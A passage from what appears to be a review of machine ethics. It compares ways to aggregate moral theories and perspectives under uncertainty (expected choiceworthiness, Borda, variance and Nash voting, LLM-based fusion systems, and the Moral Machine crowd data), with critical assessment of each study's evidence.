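If she follows her favourite theory, she convicts a man she believes is innocent, although theories with 65% of her credence rank convicting last. The Borda rule instead selects a retrial, which scores 0.35 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 = 1.34, compared with 0.34 + 0.31 × 2 = 0.96 for acquitting and 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 for convicting.

The rule does less well with the first example. If the utilitarian theory only ranks A above B above C, and the duty-based theory only ranks C above B above A, every option scores 1 and B loses its lead. MacAskill and colleagues accept this tie because they consider a preference for the middle option a form of risk aversion, and their version of MEC is neutral about risk. B's lead in this example therefore depends on theories that can assign B a value of 8 rather than 1, and a machine that only has rankings cannot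 count on it.

Borda scores also depend on how someone divides up the options. Suppose a designer adds a second version of A, called A2, that both theories rank just below A. The utilitarian ranking is now A, A2, B, C, and the duty-based ranking is C, B, A, A2. A scores 2, B and C score 1.5 each, and A2 scores 1. Adding a near-duplicate that nobody would choose has broken the tie in A's favour. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity as an objection to the rule.

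Many voting theorists prefer methods that compare options head to head and elect any option that beats all the others. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because raising the credence in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's own standards. In their example, a military commander is choosing among four plans and has some credence in five theories. Under one head-to-head method, she should equip her soldiers with heavier weapons. New arguments then raise her credence in a strict non-consequentialist theory from 1/16 to 1/4, and under the same method she should now bomb an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks lower. Under the Borda rule, the same change in credence moves her from bombing a hospital, which the theory ranks last, to the heavier weapons, which it ranks second. The problem with head-to-head methods matters for machines whose developers expect to revise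 the credences.

### Scores on different scales

Even when every theory gives numerical scores, the numbers may not share a unit. Multiplying the duty-based theory's scores in the A/B/C example by ten preserves its ranking of the options and the relative gaps between them. But the totals become 5 for A, 44 for B and 50 for C, so C wins. Somebody has to decide which scale is right, and the theories themselves may not settle it. MacAskill and colleagues compare a rights-based theory that forbids killing one person to save fifty with a utilitarian theory that requires it. They find no intuitive answer as to under which theory more is at stake.

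An extreme version of the problem is fanaticism, which *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes as a theory with low credence having an outsized effect on the result. One example is the absolute prohibition on torture. If a terrorist knows where a ticking bomb is, a deontological theory may give torturing him a negative score an order of magnitude larger than the one a consequentialist would give.

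Adding a third theory with a credence of only 0.02 overturns the result of the A/B/C example. This invented theory is neutral about A and C but treats B as an atrocity.

| Option | Utilitarian (0.49) | Duty-based (0.49) | Third theory (0.02) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| B | 8 | 8 | −1,000 | −12.16 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.9 |

B drops from first to last, although theories with 98% of the credence strongly support it. Any score below −147 from the third theory would cause this drop. If that theory treats B as infinitely bad, any credence in it above zero is enough.

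The line between sensible caution and fanaticism is hard to draw. The argument against following the most likely theory multiplies credence by stakes, so a less likely theory sometimes wins because more is at stake on it. The same multiplication leads to fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a moderate case, Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to people in extreme poverty. From an estimate that saving a child's life costs about $3,200, they reason that the moral stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times those if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times. A credence of 10% in his conclusion then makes giving the appropriate choice, while someone with a credence below 1% can keep the money. They can set these rough limits on the stakes by comparing the donation with rescuing a drowning child. A machine needs similar limits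 for every theory it uses.

### Putting the theories on an equal footing

One common reply is variance normalisation, which adjusts each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same spread. For each theory, the machine subtracts the average score from every score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It then multiplies each adjusted score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results as before.

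In the fanaticism example, normalisation changes the third theory's scores from 0, −1,000 and 0 to 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. At a credence of 0.02, the theory now lowers B's total by only about 0.03. The totals are −0.21 for A, 0.43 for B and −0.21 for C, so B wins again. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten before normalisation also has no effect on the result.

Normalisation can remove information about the stakes. If the machine normalises over only two options, dividing by the standard deviation always leaves their scores exactly 2 apart, whether the choice is trivial or catastrophic according to the theory. The machine then always follows the theory with more credence, and in the case with credences of 51% and 49%, it again chooses the gravely wrong option. Bogosian wanted to avoid this by measuring the spread over a representative set of actions, including ones not currently available,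 so that the scores would reflect whether a decision is important by a theory's standards. Choosing that set is difficult, and Takeshita and colleagues measured the spread over the available options instead.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested normalisation on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem. The agent could stand on a switch to divert a trolley from a track with X people to a track with one. Utilitarian scores counted everyone harmed, while deontological scores counted only harm that the agent caused. The method, which they call variance voting, averages each theory's spread over all the situations the agent meets, so it keeps some information about the stakes. Their agent diverted the trolley more readily as X grew.

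In a harder version, it could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert to a track with 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With five people on the main track and equal credences, plain MEC gives totals of −2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, the same pattern as A, B and C. Variance voting also produced this compromise. The agent diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X grew.

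In another version, Ecoffet and Lehman exposed a weakness by adding a "doomsday" action that would harm a large number of people. It scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose this action, but adding it caused the agent to do nothing in many situations where it had previously diverted the trolley.

An agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology must decide whether to divert a trolley from ten people towards one. With only these two options, each theory's scores are 2 apart after normalisation, so utilitarianism wins and the agent diverts the trolley. Adding a doomsday option that both theories rank last stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and ten shrinks to about 0.06. The deontological difference between causing harm and doing nothing is still about 0.22. After weighting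 by credence, the difference is 0.04 in favour of diverting the trolley and 0.09 in favour of doing nothing, so the agent does nothing and nine more people are harmed.

Plain MEC does not have this problem, because adding an option does not change the other options' scores. A designer could fix this example by removing options that are worse than another option under every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend the fix to more complicated cases.

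Ecoffet and Lehman relate the trade-off to Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to this result from social choice theory, no deterministic voting system can meet two reasonable conditions at once unless it simply follows one voter. The system must never choose an option when every voter prefers another, and adding an option that doesn't win must never change the outcome. They prove that variance voting satisfies only the first condition.

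### Voting with a budget, and bargaining

Ecoffet and Lehman also tried an approach they call Nash voting, in which a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program spends an equal budget on votes for or against the possible actions, and the system multiplies its votes by the credence in its theory. Because the budgets are equal, a theory cannot gain influence through extreme scores, and the doomsday action made no difference to the outcome.

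But the programs learned to vote tactically. In the basic trolley problem, each used its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won whether two people or many were on the track. When each run contained two trolley problems and the programs had no information about the stakes of the second, they learned to save some of their budget, and the stakes began to affect the outcome. In the version with the large man, the system almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley. It pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had slightly more credence. It occasionally diverted the trolley if the programs had trained without information about the opposing theory. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that training often failed to stabilize.

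In a moral parliament, each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain over decisions and then vote. In the A/B/C example, two equally large groups of delegates could each expect 5 points from a coin toss between A and C, but 8 from agreeing on B, so both have a reason to choose B. Delegates with 2% of the votes could not impose their theory's view on the rest, however extreme its scores. According to an AI safety textbook's section also titled *Moral Uncertainty*, AI systems could simulate such a parliament, with delegates for important moral views or for the people affected.

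The negotiations are hard to specify. Someone has to decide what delegates may trade, how long they may bargain and what happens if they fail to agree, and different choices could produce different verdicts. Nash voting illustrates what can go wrong when theories have proportionate influence but their delegates cannot make deals.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested their methods in tiny environments with scores they wrote themselves, and they do not argue that any one method is best. They found that designers can change the credences without retraining an agent, provided it has trained on a wide range of them. In later work, Szabo and Modgil also use credences and choiceworthiness scores, but let the credences change with the context in which the agent acts.

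### A working system and its results

Takeshita and colleagues built a version that judges written descriptions of actions. They took DeBERTa-v3, a language model from 2021, and trained three copies on separate parts of ETHICS, a dataset of moral examples. The utilitarian model produces a score directly. The deontological model estimates the probability that an action is permissible. The virtue model picks the character trait that best fits the action from a list of 695, and its score is how positive or negative that word is. The system normalises the three scores and adds them, giving each theory equal credence.

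Takeshita and colleagues tested the combined system on everyday moral judgments from another part of ETHICS. It agreed with the labels in 82.3% of cases, compared with 77.1% for the virtue model, 76.5% for the utilitarian model and 71.5% for the deontological model.

The five-point improvement over the best single model may have little to do with moral uncertainty. Combining several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy on any subject because their mistakes partly cancel out, and Takeshita and colleagues expected a gain for this reason. The test also measures agreement with common-sense morality, even though the researchers used moral theories partly because common sense may be wrong.

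The models represent their theories only loosely. In the utilitarian examples, for instance, crowdworkers rated the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected.

In a second test, three philosophy PhD students assessed the system's verdicts on pairs of actions and compared them with Delphi's. After setting aside four pairs that lacked context, they agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs and with Delphi on 13. A difference of one pair is too small to show that either is better. Because the system normalised over two actions at a time with equal credences, its weighted sum amounted to a majority vote among the three models. A strong verdict against an action from one model could not outweigh weak verdicts for it from the other two, and MEC is supposed to handle such cases better than a vote does.

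Takeshita and colleagues did not test the system on moral dilemmas, and the common-sense examples leave out controversial topics. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the conflicts in which Yaacov expects aggregation to have an advantage.

They had hoped that showing each theory's output beside the combined verdict would work as a kind of explanation, but all three students said that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two said that neither would help anyone else, because neither gives reasons. A user can see that the utilitarian model scored an action highly, but not what benefit the score was based on or who would receive it.

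## Merging several moral perspectives with language models

The models Takeshita and colleagues combined gave only scores, without reasons a user could examine. Chat models can put a perspective's recommendation into words, so a designer can combine whole answers as well as numbers. Yaacov bases much of his verdict about aggregation on two systems of this kind. One, from IBM, merges written answers, and the other, from ETH Zürich, turns the opinions of five moral perspectives into a reward for a learning agent. A third system, published in August 2026, after Yaacov's paper, splits the answers into single claims and ranks the claims.

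### Five agents and a moral profile

The IBM system starts from the idea that an acceptable answer in one culture or context may be inappropriate in another. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, therefore describe each user by a moral profile, a list of numbers for how strongly the person adheres to each of five values. The values are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which moral psychologists use to describe how people's moral judgments differ. If r₁ to r₅ measure how well an answer satisfies each value, and c₁ to c₅ are the numbers in the profile, the answer's total for that user is

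c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + c₄r₄ + c₅r₅

This has the same form as expected choiceworthiness, but a profile number records what the user cares about, rightly or wrongly, and is not a credence.

Suppose a woman asks whether to report a friend who is stealing from their employer. In this invented example, "report it" scores 0.9 for authority and 0.2 for loyalty, "talk to your friend first" scores 0.4 and 0.8, and the other three values make no difference. If her profile gives authority a weight of 1 and loyalty a weight of 0.5, reporting wins by 1.0 to 0.8. If the weights are swapped, talking wins by 1.0 to 0.65.

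To build the IBM system, Dognin and colleagues first trained a classifier for each value, which estimates the probability that an answer is acceptable by that value. They then made five copies of OpenAssistant, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, and trained each copy, or "moral agent", by reinforcement learning with one classifier's output as the reward. Another copy, the aggregator, receives the question, the profile and the agents' five answers, and writes a single answer without calculating the sum described above. They trained it on 91,000 examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions and replies that people have annotated with moral values, and rewarded it for reproducing the corpus's reference answers.

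The combining rule is therefore a neural network that has learned to imitate text. Nobody specified how much a high number for authority should change the answer. Dognin and colleagues report no test in which they changed the profile and kept the question the same, so their results don't show whether the profile affects the answers at all.

Yaacov's description of this system differs slightly from the paper's. He says the agents produce short moral statements, which the system merges using weights learned from similar contexts. In the paper, the agents write full answers and the profile comes with the question. If the aggregator does follow the profile, the user's priorities set the weights, so someone who cares little about fairness will get advice that gives it little weight.

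### Conformity and word overlap

Dognin and colleagues tested the agents on 5,000 questions from the corpus that were not used to train them. The classifiers then estimated how likely each agent's answers were to conform to its value.

| Value | OpenAssistant before training | Agent trained on that value |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 74.38% | 98.20% |
| Care | 74.70% | 96.74% |
| Sanctity | 78.37% | 93.05% |
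| Fairness | 85.20% | 92.40% |
| Authority | 91.58% | 98.83% |

All five rates rose, and the loyalty agent gained nearly 24 percentage points. But the same classifiers supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the table mainly shows that the training worked as designed. An agent that learned to raise its loyalty classifier score without giving better advice about loyalty would do just as well.

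The classifiers also count neutral answers as conforming, because Dognin and colleagues sorted the human annotations into negative and non-negative. An agent could raise its loyalty rate by saying nothing disloyal or by avoiding the subject. The table gives each agent's rate only for its own value, so the loyalty agent may have become less fair without the table showing it. That would matter a good deal to anyone merging its answers with those of the other agents.

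Dognin and colleagues evaluated the merged answers with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "You should tell her the truth", the opposite advice, "You should not tell her the truth", gets a single-word ROUGE score of 0.92 because it contains all six reference words and only one more. "Be honest with her" gives the same advice as the reference but scores 0.2 because it shares only the word "her".

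The trained aggregator scored highest on these measures. A prompted Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and OpenAssistant without the moral training scored lower, at about the same level. The same Llama model scored lowest when Dognin and colleagues gave it the five agents' answers and asked it to merge them.

That last result casts doubt on whether merging perspectives produced the gain. The aggregator was trained on 91,000 reference answers from the corpus that also supplied the test, and the Llama model was not. When Llama ran without the agents, its prompt contained sample questions and answers from the corpus. Replacing those samples with the agents' answers lowered its score. The most likely explanation is that models score higher on ROUGE when they have been exposed to the style of the reference answers.

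Dognin and colleagues could train OpenAssistant on the same 91,000 questions, profiles and reference answers, but without the agents' answers, to help test whether those answers contribute anything. If it scored as high as the aggregator, the five agents would not be improving the ROUGE score.

### Perspectives as sensors

The ETH Zürich system has an explicit rule for combining moral perspectives. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, borrow the rule from engineering, where several sensors may give conflicting readings about what is wrong with a machine. In their system, five moral perspectives take the place of the sensors: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics.

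One language model, GPT-4o-mini, represents all five perspectives. Its instructions describe every perspective, and each prompt instructs it to put a credence of 1 in one of them and 0 in the rest. The model reads a description of the situation, reasons about what to do, and then divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions.

The rule for merging these beliefs has several steps.

1. For each pair of perspectives, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
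2. It averages each perspective's divergence from the other four. The smaller this average, the more credible the rule takes the perspective to be.
3. It adjusts the credibility by entropy, which is high when a perspective spreads its belief evenly over the actions and low when it concentrates on one.
4. It uses the results as weights in an average of the five sets of beliefs.
5. It combines this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a method for pooling evidence, and uses the result as a reward for each action.

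Because each belief concerns a single action, the calculation reduces to two lines:

wᵢ ∝ exp(Hᵢ) / dᵢ

reward(j) ∝ (Σ wᵢ · Bᵢⱼ)⁵

Here Bᵢⱼ is the belief of perspective i in action j, dᵢ is the perspective's average divergence from the others, and Hᵢ is its entropy. The weights add up to 1, and so do the rewards. (If all five perspectives agree exactly, every divergence is zero and the formula divides by zero, so a program has to treat that case separately.)

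In an example with two actions, A and B, four perspectives each assign 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while the fifth assigns 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B. Equal weighting would give the fifth perspective 20% of the influence. Because its average divergence is four times that of each other perspective, its credibility is 1/17, or about 6%. The entropy adjustment then lowers its weight to about 4.5%, because its distribution is more concentrated than the others. The weighted average for A is 0.67, and raising the averages to the fifth power widens the gap between A and B further.

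Dubey and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones. In this invented case the four rules give very different rewards.

| Combining rule | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Highest belief held by any perspective | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Plain average | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Dubey and colleagues' rule | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The five perspectives favoured A by only 0.58 to 0.42 on average, but the rule has made them nearly unanimous. This makes sense for sensors, because they all measure the same fact and a reading far from the others probably comes from a faulty instrument. But a moral perspective that disagrees with the others may include a consideration they leave out. If four perspectives favoured heavily sedating Mr Johnson and only care ethics objected, the rule would discard most of the objection because no other perspective shared it, and a little more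 because it was firm.

The rule protects against fanaticism. A perspective with an extreme view cannot dominate, because its beliefs must add up to 1 and its isolation reduces its influence. But the fixed total also prevents the beliefs from showing how much is at stake. The numbers can be the same for a perspective on which B is slightly better and one on which A would be a catastrophe.

Compromise options can still do well under this rule, as long as the perspectives have graded beliefs. In the earlier example, a utilitarian theory scored A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0, and a duty-based theory scored them at 0, 8 and 10. Converted into beliefs, these scores become 0.56, 0.44 and 0 for the utilitarian theory and 0, 0.44 and 0.56 for the duty-based one. With only these two perspectives, the rule gives B a reward of 0.56 and A and C 0.22 each. If each perspective instead assigns 0.9 to its top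 option and 0.1 to B, B's reward is about 0.02. The case for aggregation therefore depends on whether a language model, when prompted to represent one theory, assigns a belief to the second-best option that reflects how good it is under that theory.

### Milk, babies and trapped grandmothers

Dubey and colleagues use the combined beliefs to retrain an agent that has already learned a task. The new reward has two parts: a penalty for departing from the agent's original behaviour, which keeps it competent at the task, and the combined belief in the action it has just taken. The agent keeps its original goal, and the moral reward affects only how it pursues that goal.

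The system scores possible actions during training, although Yaacov writes as if it scores them and then selects one. In the first test environment, for instance, the agent acts on eight numbers that give its own position and those of its target and the nearest baby of each of two kinds, and it does not receive the language model's written reasons.

That environment is a grid of 8 by 8 squares. A robot has to cross a room with five crying babies and six sleeping ones to fetch milk from the opposite corner in as few steps as possible. Walking onto a crying baby's square soothes it, and walking onto a sleeping baby's square wakes it. There are 3,432 shortest paths, so the robot can usually soothe crying babies and avoid waking sleeping ones without taking longer. In the other environment, the agent drives on a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid other cars, change lanes as little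 as possible, and rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic by driving through their positions.

Both environments come from *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which deals only with ethical decisions that are independent of the agent's goal. Its aim was to find guidelines that everyone normally follows, such as helping injured people. The environments are a poor test of moral pluralism because the conflict is between finishing a task and behaving decently along the way, and hardly any moral theory favours behaviour such as waking babies.

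In the milk task, the retrained agent learned the ethical behaviour almost perfectly, but a hand-written reward of plus 1 for each crying baby and minus 1 for each sleeping one did better. The retrained agent also did not always find an ideal path, because GPT-4o-mini is weak at spatial reasoning. It sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then moved right anyway to get closer to the milk, when moving up would have brought it just as close. The stronger GPT-4o did better with a similar prompt. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well not make this mistake.

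Here the single perspectives did reasonably well. Care ethics alone produced what Dubey and colleagues call the ideal behaviour towards crying babies. When they asked the language model to act as a moral agent without naming a theory, it woke more sleeping babies and soothed fewer crying ones. Spelling out a perspective evidently helped, but this doesn't show that combining five perspectives works better than using one.

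The driving task provides better evidence for the system. The handwritten reward gave 400 points for rescuing a grandmother and 20 for staying in lane, which made the agent pursue rescues and led to many collisions and lane changes. An agent trained on simulated human feedback rescued about 10 grandmothers and had about 4 collisions. The agent trained on the merged perspectives rescued more grandmothers than the feedback agent but fewer than the handwritten-reward agent, without losing most of its ability to drive. It still hit more cars than the original agent, which ignored grandmothers.

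Its balanced behaviour suggests that merged perspectives can replace some hand-tuning when a designer doesn't know how many points a rescue is worth. But a designer could also have tried 200 points instead of 400, and Dubey and colleagues do not report results for the handwritten reward at other settings.

The choice of combining rule mattered, but not consistently. In the milk task, the rule that takes the highest belief gave the results closest to those of their own rule. In the driving task, only majority voting came close, and only on the number of rescues. Their rule mostly did best on the ethical goals, except for lane changes. They conclude that a rule's effect varies with the environment, which is a problem for anyone who must choose a rule before knowing the environment.

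Dubey and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and recommend it for routine, low-stakes tasks such as those of a kitchen robot. Nobody has yet asked people whether they approve of what the agents do. The researchers propose user studies and assessments by ethicists to find out.

### Ranking single claims

Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, reuse the Moral Integrity Corpus and the five values of the IBM system, which Bouneffouf also worked on. They see a problem with merging whole answers, because an answer often contains several moral claims, some of which repeat or contradict claims in the other answers. The merging model may mix these claims together.

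They again train five copies of OpenAssistant, but each copy now learns to prefer better answers to worse ones from examples labelled with its value. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, then splits each answer into "moral units", which are phrases or short sentences that make one moral claim each. The system pools the units from all five copies and forms every possible pair, so ten units make 45 pairs.

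A classifier gives each pair five scores, one for each value. After this, it doesn't matter which agent wrote a claim. The five "scoring systems" that the method then combines are the five outputs of this one classifier.

Wu and colleagues then combine the scoring systems in every possible group of two or more. Five systems make 26 such groups, and four formulas for each group give 104 combined rankings. Two of the formulas average the scores, with or without weights, and the other two average the ranks. A figure skating example in their appendix shows why this matters. Two judges give a skater 10, and a third, who is manipulating the result, gives her 7. Adding up the scores puts her last among eight skaters. Adding up the ranks puts her second, because the third judge's score counts only as a last place, however low it is. Ranks limit the influence of one extreme judge because they leave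 out the size of the differences between scores, which is also why the Borda rule doesn't account for stakes.

The system keeps the five most "diverse" of the 104 combinations, meaning those that differ most from the rest on average. It repeats the process with those five until almost no diversity remains, or for at most six rounds, and then averages the ranks of the last five. GPT-4.1-nano turns the winning pair of claims into a fluent answer. The procedure uses no moral profile, so two people who ask the same question get the same treatment.

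Wu and colleagues treat difference in largely the opposite way from Dubey and colleagues, who give less weight to a perspective that stands apart. Wu and colleagues keep the scoring systems that stand apart for the next round. Their weighted average of scores also gives such systems more influence, though their weighted average of ranks gives them less. But their measure of diversity can miss moral conflict completely, because it compares two systems by sorting each one's scores from highest to lowest and measuring the typical gap between the sorted lists.

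Suppose the loyalty scores for three pairs of claims are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the authority scores for the same pairs are 0, 0.5 and 1. The two values rank the pairs in opposite order, but the measured diversity is zero because both lists are 1, 0.5, 0 when sorted. A third system that scores the pairs 1, 0.9 and 0 ranks them in the same order as loyalty, yet its diversity from loyalty is 0.23. The measure depends on how the scores are spread, regardless of which pair gets which score.

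### How much of the gain comes from fusion

Wu and colleagues score the answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer's words are to those of a reference answer in a language model's internal representation. It penalizes paraphrasing less than ROUGE does. The test set has 11,375 questions. The ablation study, which removes parts of the system one at a time, is more informative than the main result.

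| Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Weakest single agent (care) | 0.8533 |
| GPT-4.1-nano merges the five whole answers | 0.8621 |
| Best single agent (loyalty) | 0.8663 |
| The five agents debate for two rounds | 0.8698 |
| Best 2025 version of the IBM system | 0.8754 |
| Random pair of claims | 0.8827 |
| One round of fusion | 0.9007 |
| Full system | 0.9098 |

The full system scores 0.0435 above the best single agent. Choosing a pair of claims at random, which involves no moral weighing, already achieves 0.0164 of that gain, more than a third, and also beats the debate and the IBM system. In explaining why two pairs of claims score lower than one, Wu and colleagues point out that the reference answers in this corpus are usually short. Cutting a long answer down to two claims probably makes it more like them.

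The remaining 0.0271 does come from choosing the pair by fusion. *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) describes an earlier, single-round version that reached 0.8849. It is less clear what the choice improves. Wu and colleagues trained their classifier on the corpus's human-revised answers, the kind of text that BERTScore later uses as the reference, so pairs that score highly may simply resemble that text. The ablation study has no version that picks the pair with the highest total score without searching for diversity, so it can't separate the contribution of fusion from that of the classifier.

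Prompting a model to merge whole answers worked badly in both studies. GPT-4.1-nano's merged answers scored below the best single agent's, and in the IBM study the Llama model that merged the agents' answers came last among the systems compared.

Wu and colleagues also tried their fusion method on everyday moral judgments from ETHICS, the dataset that Takeshita and colleagues used. This time they fused five ordinary text classifiers, none of which represents a moral perspective. The best single classifier was right in 89.7% of cases, and the fused result was right in 92.2%. So the gain that Takeshita and colleagues found may also owe little to moral pluralism.

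Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture value alignment, and they call human evaluation essential. BERTScore compares a response with a reference answer, which is one acceptable reply to the question. When reasonable people disagree, a good response that takes a different side from the reference will score badly, and pluralism is supposed to help in those cases.

### Are the perspectives distinct?

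Merging five perspectives is only worthwhile if they are distinct. In the Zürich system, one language model generates all five, so they share its blind spots. If GPT-4o-mini misreads where a baby is, all five perspectives may repeat the error, and the combining rule will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

The descriptions in the prompt are also rough. They group ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interest, with utilitarianism under consequentialism, and they put moral particularism, which rejects general theories, under care ethics. In the driving task, the consequentialist perspective favored staying in the lane and led to fewer rescued grandmothers than the others. This might surprise a utilitarian, and it could be due more to the prompt's wording than to the theory. Dubey and colleagues accept that fixed, separate clusters simplify moral thought,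 but chose them for clarity.

Few researchers check whether a model's verdicts fit the moral theory it is meant to represent. Takeshita and colleagues did so on a small scale by asking philosophy students to judge the verdicts. The students approved all 12 of the utilitarian ones, 13 of the 15 deontological ones and all 17 from virtue ethics.

*MoralReason* (2025) reports a larger test that tried to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide by one moral theory at a time, and scored how closely its decisions matched each theory on unfamiliar cases. Before training, the model scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology. Training on utilitarianism worked so well that the other two scores fell to 0.022 and 0.014. Training on deontology also succeeded, but training on virtue ethics brought no improvement, possibly because the model already favored virtue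 ethics.

Those numbers measure how training on one perspective affects the others, which the IBM table does not. They also suggest that an aggregator with equal weights may not treat its perspectives equally. If the underlying model leans towards virtue ethics, some of that leaning could carry over into what it writes as a utilitarian.

### Comparisons on the same cases

Testing Yaacov's claim that aggregation does better than current machine ethics models would require running both kinds of system on the same cases. Several teams have compared an aggregating system with its own parts. The merged system did better in the studies by Takeshita and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. Dubey and colleagues had mixed results, since care ethics alone was enough for the crying babies.

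Comparisons with rules are harder to find. The nearest is in the Zürich study, which trained one agent on simulated "human" feedback from a program that follows set ethical rules with some randomness. The agent with five merged perspectives outperformed this one in the milk task and rescued more grandmothers in the driving task. The rules themselves may not be the reason, since the program rescued more grandmothers when it drove than the agent trained on its feedback did. Some of the shortfall therefore arose in training.

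None of these teams compared a written set of rules, such as MedEthEx's, with merged perspectives on cases where values conflict. A small comparison would not be hard to arrange. Bioethicists could first judge written versions of the 14 possible cases that MedEthEx did not learn from, without seeing any system's answers. One language model could then judge the same cases three times, first from a single moral perspective, then with five perspectives merged, and then with MedEthEx's four conditions in its prompt. Using one model throughout would make it easier to trace differences in the answers to the method.

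## Combining the moral judgments of many people

In the IBM and Zürich systems, language models supply the moral perspectives. Other designers collect judgments from the public and combine them, a method called social aggregation. The best-known attempt began as a website about self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues launched the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

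*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The manuscript version puts the number of participants at over 2.3 million. Each session contains 13 accidents, which vary in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

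The researchers measured how much a factor mattered by comparing how often visitors spared characters with opposite attributes, averaging over everything else in the scenarios. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. Visitors showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

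About 490,000 visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women's preference was stronger. Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. People in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

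Awad and colleagues do not conclude that cars should do what the public prefers. In 2017, a German government commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. This prohibition conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion here, but will have to explain themselves when a car sacrifices a child.

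The site's visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any population. Awad and colleagues point out that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more like those from the United States, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the answers reflect real differences between countries, but it doesn't show that the visitors think like other people in their countries.

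### From clicks to a verdict

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used part of this dataset to build a program that can make choices in new cases. This part contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. Their method has four steps.

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The program fits a model to each voter's answers. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers and how many are elderly women, and gives the voter a weight for each feature.
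3. It averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In a new dilemma, it scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues intend the last step only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law does not settle. They average the models in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run all 1.3 million.

An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The model treats people as slightly unpredictable, so the chance that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z depends on the gap between their scores:

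P(x over z) = Φ(score(x) − score(z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 69%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

In an invented example with only two features, a car can spare either five adults or two children.

| Voter | Weight per person | Extra weight per child | Score for five adults | Score for two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
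| Ben | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Two of the three voters would spare the adults, but the averaged model spares the children. Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the voters' scores, so one voter with large weights can outweigh two with small ones. In this model, a large weight means that a person's choices are more predictable, not necessarily that the person cares more. Someone who spares the child every time gets a larger weight than someone who does so most of the time, and so has more influence on the average.

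Noothigattu and colleagues checked how often such disagreements arise. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the result of a vote among the fitted models, but the comparison did not test whether the choices were right or whether the models matched the voters.

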